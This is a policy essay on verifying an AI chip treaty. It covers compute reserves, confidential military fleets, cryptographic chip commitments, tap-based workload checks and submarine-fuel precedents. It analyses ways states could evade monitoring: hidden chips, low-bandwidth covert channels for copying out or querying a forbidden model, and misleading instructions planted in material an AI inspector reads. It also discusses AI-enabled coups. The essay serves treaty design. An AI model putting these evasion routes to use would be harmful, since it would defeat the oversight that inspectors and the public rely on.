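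A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed the geology and engineering most favourable to a cheat, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to the ban. An opponent of a chip treaty could argue the same way about every hiding place anyone can imagine.

The argument is persuasive about monitoring how chips are used. It applies less to counting them, because inspectors can't tell from a serial number what work a chip does, and the host can switch its machines off before an inspection. But if the count leaves a gap, inspectors will want to enter places the host never listed, and some of those will be military, as in North Korea. Routine accounting might therefore run for years without starting Daley's loop, but one large gap could start it in a week. This is another reason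 to spend money on records, since inspectors will request access less often if documents can explain the gaps.

Some researchers hope technology will break the loop by proving compliance without exposing anything else. Baker and colleagues think several such systems are plausible but say many are not yet built or tested. Daley wants the same property, which he calls filterability, and points to work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He notes that nobody has shown filterability for a whole treaty facing a hostile state. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be expensive, but it would leave few workloads whose details could leak.

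Panda and McKeon agree with Daley that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification. They also warn against planning around the worst case, which drives each turn of the loop. But their examples include the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspections they call extremely intrusive. Moscow and Washington accepted those inspections because both wanted the treaty. Leaders can therefore overcome the danger Daley describes, and he doesn't claim to have measured how strong the loop is.

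The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects on more basic grounds that it is a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its inputs, including chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against expecting a chip count to settle the rivalry, but a weaker one against counting chips, because they are among those inputs and their number can be checked.

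Daley expects to slow the loop, not to end it. He proposes that both sides test detection methods together before their positions harden, and that a trusted panel examine possible ways of cheating and publish its conclusions without the details. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent when it developed and tested the monitoring ideas later used in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley accepts that there isn't that much time for AI.

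The parties could also agree in advance on what response each kind of gap permits. For example, a gap smaller than twice the account's error might permit only written questions. A larger gap that lasts for two quarters might entitle inspectors to see records and check serial numbers at declared sites. To enter an undeclared site, they might need at least one piece of evidence from outside the account, such as a power line or a witness. Opponents could still object that the scheme is too weak, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which country would have the next gap.

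## Keeping a declared reserve

Some holders would hide chips only as insurance, such as a general who wants a few that a rival can't switch off. An authority can weaken that motive by letting holders keep spare computing power openly. A declared reserve consists of chips, or rights to computing time, that a state or company holds back for an emergency and reports as a reserve. Its size should depend on which emergencies the owner fears.

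### What a reserve is for

Governments fear losing their supply of chips because so few firms control it. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Politics can also interrupt supply. In January 2025 the US government capped exports of computing power to most countries, though it has since withdrawn the caps. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the caps showed other governments that Washington could control their access, and that even close allies now want computing from outside the United States. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration calling for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply-chain disruption. VOA's account of the declaration (2026) mentions no shared stock of chips.

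A country that loses its supply still has the chips it already owns. At the failure rate of 9 per cent a year given earlier, a reserve of 90,000 H100e would replace a year's failures in a fleet of 1 million. If competitors' stock grew 2.5-fold that year, the country would need another 1.5 million to keep level with them. A country that rents its computing from foreign cloud companies is much more exposed, because they can end its access in a day.

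In a national emergency, an agency may suddenly need more computing than it has. During the Iran war of 2026, US forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, against 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave that figure in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* and said that the worry of running out of compute kept him awake. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a US think tank, reports that the daily volume of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) rose by 4,425 per cent and peaked at 20 billion.

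That peak needed fewer chips than the percentage suggests. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token, so 20 billion tokens take 4 × 10^21 operations. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed does about 8.5 × 10^18 operations a day, so about 470 would be enough. A model ten times larger would need about 4,700. This estimate leaves out retraining, image analysis and uneven demand within a day. Still, the military seems to have been short of chips cleared for secret work, even though the country as a whole had plenty.

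The third fear is that a rival will break an agreement. A state that has stopped training large models may want to be able to restart at once if the other side cheats. No fixed number of chips settles this fear, because the reserve has to match whatever the rival could mobilise.

### Sealed chips, requisitions and contracts

| | Chips under seal | Running chips that the state may requisition | Contracts for priority time |
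|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Weeks or months with a powered building, years without one | Days | Days, if both sides have prepared |
| Cost while waiting | Purchase price and loss of value | Little, or some extra capacity | A fee or other government business |
| Cost in an emergency | Installation and electricity | Compensation and delays to other work | Rent |
| What an inspector checks | Seals, serial numbers and a working sample | Serial numbers and a drill | The contract, the provider's other promises and a drill |

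For a sealed reserve, the owner puts chips in a warehouse, an inspector records their serial numbers, and both sides close the doors with seals that show tampering. The inspector also has to test a random sample, as with the chip register, to check that the boxes contain working chips.

Sealed chips are of little use without electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany. It also reports that a Texas site with about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has more than 200 megawatts of capacity. A state without a spare site would have to remove working chips to install the reserve, and would gain only the difference in performance between the two. To avoid this, it needs to keep a powered building empty as well, which adds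 to the cost and gives the inspector a second place to watch.

Chips that are already running can be put to use much faster. In March 2020, US agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium to lend supercomputers to researchers working on COVID-19. It had a working process within its first week and went on to support more than 100 projects. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version. The government would pay for extra capacity when an agency or laboratory installed a new machine, and the operator could use that capacity for its own work in normal times. In return, the operator would have to hand over a much larger share of the machine in an emergency.

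This arrangement keeps every chip busy, but the machines' usual users lose computing time in a crisis. The consortium's work on the pandemic delayed other research. A company would want compensation, and a government would need the legal power to take over the company's machines. The chip register already lists these machines under their owner's name. The authority should record the state's right to requisition them as a note on that entry, because a second entry would count the same chips twice.

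A company can contract to give the state priority on its machines. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the Pentagon to negotiate access to commercial data centres, and to secure and certify them, during peacetime. Its model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines pledge aircraft for emergencies in exchange for peacetime government business. The military has activated that fleet three times, most recently for the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan, when the airliners carried people onwards from safer airports rather than flying into Kabul. Commercial data centres could likewise take over routine work and free the government's own chips for the most secret tasks.

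A reserve held by contract adds no new hardware for an inspector to count. The main risk is that the provider has promised the same hours to several customers, so the inspector needs to see all of the provider's commitments. A drill should also test whether the chips are available. A contract with a foreign provider is poor protection against a supply cut-off, because the provider's government could forbid it to carry out the contract.

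### Few proposals, and little stockpiling in the open

Few proposals for a compute reserve have been worked out in detail. The 2021 blueprint goes furthest, with an organisation, a budget and at least one exercise a year, but it was designed for disasters and scientific computing. It puts the programme office and the software linking the machines at $2 million a year each. The extra machines would cost far more, because the blueprint calls for spare capacity equal to about 20 per cent of what each agency spends on computing.

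Three years later the reserve still wasn't operating. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a discussion in which 20 experts, mostly officials, worked through scenarios of a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The participants hadn't settled what the reserve should focus on, and the report found that agencies' lack of legal authority to take part would be a major obstacle. The reserve now has a pilot office whose members include the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. The latest activity on the page of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

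More recent proposals concern AI directly but contain less detail. In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked leaders of Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and staff under government control. He argues that models improve within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. He gives no size or budget, and OpenAI would benefit because the government would use the chips to run models like OpenAI's.

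Katherine Carroll, a Space Force officer and fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026) against large classified stockpiles of chips, because the chips would sit idle between crises while the government bid against commercial buyers for them. Classified work must now run in dedicated sites the government controls. Carroll would let it move to commercial data centres in defined emergencies, with software keeping it separate from other customers' work. She admits that software controls aren't foolproof but thinks the extra speed may be worth the risk, since retraining a vital model could take days instead of weeks.

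Her choice looks right for a short surge in demand but weaker for a long war, in which an enemy would have time to probe the software. The Pentagon is buying its own machines anyway. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for government-owned AI computing in fiscal year 2027. Those machines would be for daily use, and the Pentagon has not said it would hold any of them in reserve.

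Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, compared a South Korean plan to government reserves of fuel and food, but the government wanted to use the chips in a national computing centre, not hold them in reserve. Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, proposes an actual reserve, but of microelectronics in general. A reserve of GPUs would also need the cabling that connects them. A white paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), which considers how the US government could acquire GPUs, adds that similar reasoning could apply to this cabling.

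Companies under export controls have bought ahead on a larger scale. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new US restrictions. The US government banned the main model in those orders two months later. The companies wanted the chips for their own services, so this was more early buying than a reserve. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is closer to a reserve, but Huawei never declared it. A declared reserve would appeal most to companies like these if they could keep it after declaring it.

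### What idle chips cost

A stored chip loses value even if it never wears out, because newer chips do the same work for less money. If a chip costs C and the performance that a dollar buys improves by a fraction r each year, the cost of buying the same performance after t years is

C / (1 + r)^t.

The table applies this to 100,000 H100s. The first row combines Astral Codex Ten's price of $40,000 with an improvement of 40 per cent a year. The second uses the 2025 price of about $31,000 and the 30 per cent improvement that Scher and Thiergart quote.

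| Price and yearly improvement | Bought for | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 and 40% | $4.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion (36%) | $0.7 billion |
| $31,000 and 30% | $3.1 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion (46%) | $0.8 billion |

Over three years the owner loses between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion, not counting the costs of interest, storage and the empty building. A shortage can slow the loss because buyers pay more for old chips. CNAS (2026) reported in May that chip production had become the tightest limit on AI computing and would probably remain so for at least a year. But a shortage also makes storage more wasteful, since someone else would have used those chips immediately.

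Renting is usually cheaper than keeping a reserve. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site of current-generation Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, so 40,000 GB200s equal 100,000 H100s. They would draw about 80 megawatts and, at that rate, rent for about $160 million a month. The three-year loss on the sealed chips would pay for 11 to 16 months of use. A government that expects to need 100,000 H100e for less time than that in any three years would save money by contracting to rent them, provided it can trust the supplier to deliver. If prices tripled in a crisis, the same money would pay for about four or five months.

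Nobody should leave installed chips switched off as a reserve, because by the same estimate the owner of an idle site with 100,000 GB200s would forgo nearly $400 million a month, or close to $5 billion a year.

A government that insists on owning the chips can at least keep them modern by rotating them. Each batch would spend three months in storage, then move to a working data centre when the next batch arrived. Holding 100,000 H100e this way means buying 400,000 a year. At $31,000 each and 30 per cent annual improvement, the delay costs about $800 million a year. That is more than the average yearly loss of about $560 million on a stock left to age, but the reserve never contains old chips. Many owners already hold something similar in their queue of chips awaiting installation. A treaty could let a state count part of that queue as its reserve, which would cost almost nothing extra.

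### Why the comparison with oil fails

Lehane's letter likens strategic compute to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Congress created in 1975 after the Arab oil embargo. Oil has the most developed reserve system of any commodity. Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency (IEA) must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They may count oil that companies hold for ordinary business, much as a state could count chips awaiting installation toward a compute reserve. Enforcement is weak, though. Australia fell below 90 days in 2012 and stayed there for years without penalty.

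The stocks have proved useful. Between 1991 and 2022, IEA members released oil together five times: during the Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina, during the Libyan civil war and twice after Russia invaded Ukraine. Oil from the US reserve can reach the market within about 13 days of a presidential order. The US Treasury estimated that the 2022 releases lowered petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon.

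However, oil doesn't become obsolete. A barrel the US government pumped into a salt cavern in 1980 still makes as much petrol as a new one, and may be worth more than it was then. The government paid an average of about $30 a barrel for its reserve and sold 180 million barrels in 2022 for about $95 each. On the assumptions above, a chip reserve stored for as long would be worthless.

The 90-day rule for oil reserves doesn't suit chips either. A country that loses its oil imports runs short within weeks because cars burn the oil, but chips keep working after imports stop. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, a country with 1 million H100e would need only about 22,000 spares to replace the chips that fail in 90 days. A rule for chips would have to be based on expected failures or emergency demand, and would need revising every year.

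Barrels of similar crude oil are interchangeable, but a model tuned for Nvidia chips may need weeks of engineering work before it runs well on another maker's chips. Countries that pooled their reserves would need common software as well as a total in H100e.

The variety of ownership in oil reserves does carry over to compute. Some IEA members own their stocks, others require companies to hold them, and a country can meet part of its duty with oil stored abroad. Because chips lose value so quickly, a compute reserve should rely much more than an oil reserve on companies' working stocks and much less on government storage.

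### When a reserve looks like preparation for a breakout

Even if a reserve reassures its owner, it may frighten a rival, because the owner could suddenly use the chips for forbidden training. Once running, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a hundred times larger than gpt-oss-120B's in about two months, at the speed MIRI assumes. Most of the rival's warning time would be the time needed to install the chips.

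The fear that the other side will break an agreement is the hardest for a reserve to address. If one side uses chips that are already running to break the agreement, the other can't wait months to install sealed ones. It needs running chips too, but those would also be the best means of breaking the agreement first. A treaty that allows ordinary AI services already leaves both sides with many running chips that can serve as the reserve, so adding 100,000 sealed chips would improve neither side's position much. Under a strict halt, with most other chips destroyed, the same 100,000 could be decisive.

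*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts some of this danger so that people can go on using today's AI. It acknowledges that if the chips remain, a breakout may be too quick for others to stop, whereas a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. This reasoning is a poor argument for keeping sealed chips, because they shorten a breakout without providing any services in the meantime.

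An equal ceiling on reserves would stop the two sides from competing to build larger ones, but it would affect them unequally. A reserve of 100,000 H100e would add about 9 per cent to Chinese companies' lawful stock at the end of 2025, but only about 0.7 per cent to that of the five largest US owners. The United States could also replace its reserve more easily, because its companies design the chips. A ceiling proportional to each side's fleet would equalise the percentages but preserve the American lead, so China has reason to refuse it.

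Seals show the other side that someone has opened the store, but they can't keep it shut. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals on its plutonium facilities and then expelled the inspectors. The world knew within days, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. A seal is only as useful as the response the parties have agreed to make when one breaks. With chips they would have weeks or months to respond, and much less if a powered building stands next to the warehouse.

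Requiring notice before release gives the rival time to ask questions. MIRI's draft sets a 14-day notice period for moving chips but lets a state move them first in an emergency, which is when a reserve is meant to be used. The parties could permit a small release immediately, say 5,000 H100e, which would have covered the wartime surge in tokens even with the larger model, and require notice for anything more. They would still have to decide who judges whether a larger emergency is real. Notice of a military emergency would also reveal to an enemy that the owner is short of computing power.

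Storing chips without networking equipment limits what the owner can do with them quickly. One server with eight H100s can run many models by itself, but large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips. A reserve without those links could meet a surge in demand for AI services but would be slow to train a new model. This limit is weak because switches and cables are cheaper than chips and easier to hide. Nvidia's newest systems also build the links into racks of 72 chips, so the owner would have to take the racks apart to remove them. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would still stay in the register because they share a building.

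A declared reserve also does little for a general who expects a rival to destroy declared chips, since the rival can find their location in the register. Dividing the reserve among many sites would help, as would contracts with data centres in friendly countries, because an attack there would bring those countries into the conflict. A general who trusts neither measure will still be tempted to hide a few chips.

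## Running a confidential government fleet inside a declared total

A government may also want to hide chips because of the work they do. A codebreaking agency will not let foreign inspectors read its files, so it would leave chips undeclared if declaring them meant exposing their workloads. A confidential government fleet removes that reason to hide chips, because the state declares how many the fleet has and keeps the number under an agreed ceiling without revealing what they compute.

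### What governments already run

Governments often call their computing "sovereign", meaning that the country controls it, usually because a domestic body owns the machines and keeps them in the country. Sovereign machines need not be secret. For example, Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol serves university researchers, and its operators publish the number of chips. Secret work also runs on systems that are only partly sovereign, such as the cloud cut off from the internet that the British Ministry of Defence contracted the US company Google to provide in September 2025, for £400 million.

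The table gives figures that governments and their suppliers have announced, with rough conversions to H100e.

| Fleet | Announced size | H100e | Workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 AMD MI300A chips | about 44,000 | Secret |
| Solstice, United States (ordered) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | about 250,000 | Open science |
| Amazon's US government regions (planned) | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | about 1.3 million, if all of it powers AI chips | Partly secret |
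| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | about 5,400 | Open research |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips | about 24,000 | Open research |
| G42, Abu Dhabi, and Humain, Saudi Arabia (approved) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each | up to about 88,000 each | Mostly commercial |
| India's secure cluster (planned) | 3,000 GPUs | depends on the model | "Sovereign and strategic" |

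The El Capitan supercomputer comes closest to a confidential government fleet. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses it to run secret simulations of nuclear warheads, but its location, chip count and measured speed are public. It led the Top500 from November 2024 until LineShine overtook it in June 2026. France's nuclear-weapons laboratory has entered machines in the same ranking. Neither the United States nor France seems to think that publishing a machine's size reveals the work done on it. A machine can also change from open to secret use while its chip count stays public. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved Venado, which has about 2,500 GH200 chips, to a classified network in 2025 and installed OpenAI's models on it.

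The US classified cloud is much less open. Amazon has run a region for top-secret work since 2014, and several competitors now offer similar services, but none of these companies publish chip counts or addresses. The 1.3 gigawatts of capacity Amazon announced in November 2025 included sites for unclassified work, and the company did not say how much was for classified work.

Other governments disclose different facts about their fleets. The French defence ministry has named the site and suppliers of Asgard, a classified AI machine that it received in 2025. The best figures for the Gulf come from the US Commerce Department, which announced the limits on chip sales to G42 and Humain. Those limits do not show how many of the chips will do secret work for the Emirati and Saudi governments. India has declared the size of its planned cluster but not what the cluster will be used for. It is separate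 from the roughly 38,000 GPUs that the government offers to researchers and start-ups through private providers. China publishes national totals, but there seems to be no official count of the chips that its army and security services run.

### Counting chips without seeing their work

Nuclear inspectors have counted warheads without seeing how they were built. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they could choose a missile at a declared base and count its warheads, which the host had first covered. Chips don't need covers, because their labels don't show what they are used for.

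A state that refuses to hand over its list of chips can instead give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of the list without revealing them. For each chip, the state writes a line with the serial number, model, site and a long random number. It puts the line through a hash function, a published formula that turns any text into a short string and that nobody can practically reverse. A fleet of 150,000 chips produces 150,000 strings, so inspectors who receive the strings can count them to get the declared total.

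Later the inspectors pick some strings at random, and the state reveals the lines behind them. The inspectors put each line through the same formula. If the result matches the string, the state has not changed that entry since it made the commitment, and the inspectors can look for the chip. The random number is necessary because serial numbers follow patterns, so without it inspectors could try every plausible line until one matched.

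Sealing the serial numbers makes it harder to trace missing chips, though. Suppose chipmakers have reported every serial number they sold, and 195,000 are missing from the state's open declarations. If the state has committed to a secret list of 150,000, the inspectors know that 45,000 chips are unaccounted for, but not which ones, so they can't trace them to a buyer. It would be better for the state to reveal the fleet's serial numbers and seal only the locations. A rival would then learn the age and models of the chips, which is probably a tolerable loss, and the serial-number audit would still work.

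A challenge need not reveal a chip's location either. The inspectors could name a serial number and give the state three days to bring the chip to a neutral room. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, 45 requests give a 90 per cent chance of exposing at least one false entry. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to enter the building under managed access, choose machines from the floor and check that each is on the list. The host can remove the storage drives beforehand. If a site declares 150,000 chips but holds 165,000, 25 random choices give a 90 per cent chance of hitting an unlisted chip.

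Armed forces may refuse such visits. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that a military that regards chips as crucial to its power will not want a rival to know where all of them are. They suggest putting such chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and close the container, and sensors inside would report any tampering. The owner could then move the container anywhere and relay the sensors' signals through its own network to hide where they came from.

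The report calls this idea highly speculative and describes three problems. A rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out a container's position from when its sensors reacted. A container with a faulty chip would have to return to the facility or run without that chip. A military might still refuse detailed checks on its work, leaving only coarser data.

Electricity is another difficulty. A container with ten of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would hold about 1,800 H100e and draw about 1.4 megawatts. A fleet of 150,000 H100e would need more than 80 such containers, each with a power supply and cooling that a satellite might detect. At the failure rate of 9 per cent a year given earlier, each container would also lose more than one chip a week. The proposal therefore suits a small fleet near the front line better than a large one.

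### Checking the work without reading it

A government could still train a forbidden model on its secret chips even if the count were perfect. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check for this without exposing the work. The state's data centre produces commitments to everything it computes, including the code, the data and the resulting model. Later, the state reveals the originals inside a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there checks that the originals match the commitments and tests them against the treaty's rules. Only the test result leaves the neutral centre, which deletes the data.

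The commitments could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some recent chips that protects data during processing and can prove which code ran. They could also come from devices that monitor the network. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. Their system also can't fully check a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, which many AI agents now do.

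An intelligence agency would object to sending its data, even encrypted, to a building it shares with a rival. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that keeps all the data on the state's own site and avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

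Cankaya's system has these steps:

1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI chips.
2. The hashes go to both sides through a split optical fibre, so the state can check that nothing else leaves with them. The state keeps the original traffic.
3. The foreign inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the state puts the matching traffic into a sealed room on its own site.
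4. At least three computer systems in the room, one trusted by the state, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, each repeat the computation and check it against the rules.
5. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If 1 per cent of the records break the rules, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, whatever the size of the fleet. If only 0.1 per cent do, they need to check 3,000 for the same chance. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take only weeks or months to install in existing data centres.

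The taps are useful only if data can't leave by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting these hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than closing them. At one kilobit a second, it would take 15 years to smuggle out a model with 120 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text a second, so someone outside could still question a forbidden model and read its answers. Limits on outgoing data are therefore better at preventing a secret model from being copied out than from being used from outside.

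Cankaya presents the draft as a set of claims for experts to correct. Parts of the system do not exist yet, including the tamper-resistant filter it needs on each network link. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use, because the taps have to surround a whole training cluster or handle much more traffic. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a secret task was permitted, and the material it inspected could contain instructions meant to mislead it. The system covers only chips behind its taps, so it can't find an undeclared data centre.

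The greatest obstacle for a secret fleet is the sealed room, where a rival's computer reads samples of the state's secret work in plain text. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The draft's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. That would remove the rival's computer, but it is slow. In one demonstration Cankaya cites, a GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens once.

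Codebreakers and weapons laboratories will therefore probably refuse workload checks for years. Governments ordering machines now can at least make later inspections less intrusive by keeping AI chips out of buildings that hold other military secrets, as Harack and colleagues advise.

### How nuclear law exempts submarine fuel

The treaty's designers could also exempt some chips from the workload checks entirely, as nuclear law does with submarine fuel. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, but they may use nuclear material for other military purposes. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for their inspection agreements, requires safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities. A submarine's reactor is military but not a weapon, so the model needed a separate procedure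 for its fuel.

Paragraph 14 sets out that procedure. The state first tells the agency what it plans to do. It confirms that it hasn't already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and commits not to make nuclear explosives from it while safeguards are suspended. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the suspension will last. Meanwhile, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

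The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it. A chip treaty could use almost the same wording, replacing the quantity and composition of the uranium with the number and models of chips.

No state has yet completed the procedure. Australia may be the first, because it plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The IAEA (2023) confirmed that Article 14 of Australia's agreement allows this if Australia and the agency make an arrangement. They were still negotiating on 11 June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). In the meantime, inspectors have visited relevant sites in Australia and taken environmental samples. The mission has also told the agency's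 board that, under the three partners' agreement, Australia can't receive any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place.

Brazil is building its own submarine and will fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Article 13 of its safeguards agreement similarly provides for "special procedures". The IAEA shares inspections there with a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency. Rauf (2026) says in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* that Brazil's talks have reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, but that other member states still lack a clear understanding of the procedures.

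Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy at the IAEA, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. With South Korea now also seeking nuclear submarines, he expects several thousand kilograms of uranium to end up outside safeguards. Australia's share will be weapon-grade, and the IAEA regards 25 kilograms of it as enough for one bomb, so every 1,000 kilograms could make 40. While the fuel is exempt, inspectors lose continuous knowledge of where it is. Rauf also objects that the AUKUS partners stopped claiming to set the standard for every other country only after China and others protested. In an earlier article for InDepthNews, he argued that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for every later applicant.

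The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, replies that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the agency may negotiate with a member in confidence. Australia will receive its reactors as welded units with fuel for the submarine's whole life, and it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactors. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. It could, but it would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel, which would take time and might be noticed. Australia's case therefore seems less dangerous than others that the wording of paragraph 14 would allow. Rauf's worry about precedent is stronger, because a later applicant might make its own fuel and offer fewer safeguards.

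Chips lack these physical obstacles. A government that wants to misuse an exempt data centre can start a forbidden training run on the same machines within minutes. Inspectors can measure submarine fuel when it returns to peaceful use and find out whether any is missing, but a returned chip carries no record of what it computed. A count can therefore expose the theft of exempt chips but not their misuse, so a chip treaty needs a tight limit on the size of the exempt fleet. Paragraph 14 sets no limit on quantity.

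The Australian talks also show that an exemption can take years to negotiate when its details are left until someone needs them. Almost five years after the AUKUS announcement, the arrangement was still unfinished. Many chips in an exempt fleet would be obsolete after a delay that long, so a chip treaty should include the reporting forms and inspection routines from the start.

### An exempt fleet of 5 per cent

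Suppose a state has 3 million H100e and a treaty exempts 5 per cent of them, or 150,000, from workload checks. If the state also hides 1.5 per cent, as in Plan A's pessimistic case, the hidden stock is 45,000 H100e, less than a third of the exempt fleet. The table shows how long each would take, at the speed MIRI assumes, to complete a training run a hundred times larger than gpt-oss-120B's.

| Chips outside workload checks | H100e | Time for the run |
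|---|---|---|
| Exempt fleet of 5% | 150,000 | 39 days |
| Exempt fleet of 2% | 60,000 | 97 days |
| Hidden stock of 1.5% | 45,000 | 130 days |
| Exempt fleet of 1% | 30,000 | 195 days |
| Exempt fleet of 0.5% | 15,000 | about 13 months |

Inspectors might take years to find half the hidden stock, which would bring 22,500 H100e under control. Negotiators could achieve the same reduction by lowering the ceiling from 5 to 4.25 per cent. A cheat hardly needs to hide chips if the exemption is generous, so the ceiling deserves more of the negotiators' attention than the last few hidden warehouses.

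A hidden chip is still worse than an exempt one, because a rival knows the size of the exempt fleet and can prepare for it, whereas hidden chips come as a surprise and show that the state has lied. This comparison assumes that the state keeps to its ceiling, so the treaty still needs the counting methods described above.

It also matters whether the treaty sets the ceiling as a percentage or a fixed number. If the state's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, a 5 per cent exemption grows from 150,000 H100e to about 1.7 million in three years, while a fixed limit of 150,000 falls to only 0.4 per cent of the stock. As with reserves, a percentage also preserves the larger power's lead. At the end of 2025, 5 per cent of the chips held by the five largest US owners was about 700,000 H100e, more than half of what Chinese companies lawfully held. If China demanded an equal number for both sides instead,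 Washington would answer that its forces already depend on more chips than that.

A treaty could also restrict what the exempt chips may do. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might allow only the everyday use of finished models in secret locations, and keep all major development at known sites. Inspectors could help enforce this rule by checking the wiring. If fast cables connect chips only in small, fixed groups, the chips can still run finished models, but training a large model across the groups becomes slow and expensive. Their report cites work by Scher and Thiergart in which such arrangements raise the cost about a hundredfold. If the run in the table took a hundred times as long, the 150,000 chips would need more than ten years.

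This check reveals very little because inspectors look at cables and never at data. But it would hamper some legitimate work, and a government could install extra cables after the inspectors left. Weapons laboratories also need large connected machines for their simulations. A workable treaty might therefore allow a small fleet with fast links and a larger one without them, and count the two separately.

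### Who watches the fleet at home

A country's own citizens, as well as foreign governments, have reason to fear a secret fleet. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes power has always needed many people to co-operate, and that AI could replace those people. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, but an AI system that obeys only the head of government might do neither.

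An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, as in the earlier estimate for wartime use, could produce about 43 million tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights. That is enough for five AI agents that each write 100 tokens a second without a break. By this rough calculation, the exempt fleet of 150,000 chips could run about 740,000 such agents, or 74,000 with a model ten times larger. Nobody knows how much of a government's work they could do, but a leader would need far fewer human accomplices to run them than to direct the same number of officials.

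Defenders of secret programmes reply that democracies already supervise them. In the United States, two congressional committees oversee the intelligence agencies, inspectors general investigate abuses, and Congress must approve the money for any new fleet. In Britain, a judge must approve a minister's warrant before the agencies can use their most intrusive surveillance powers.

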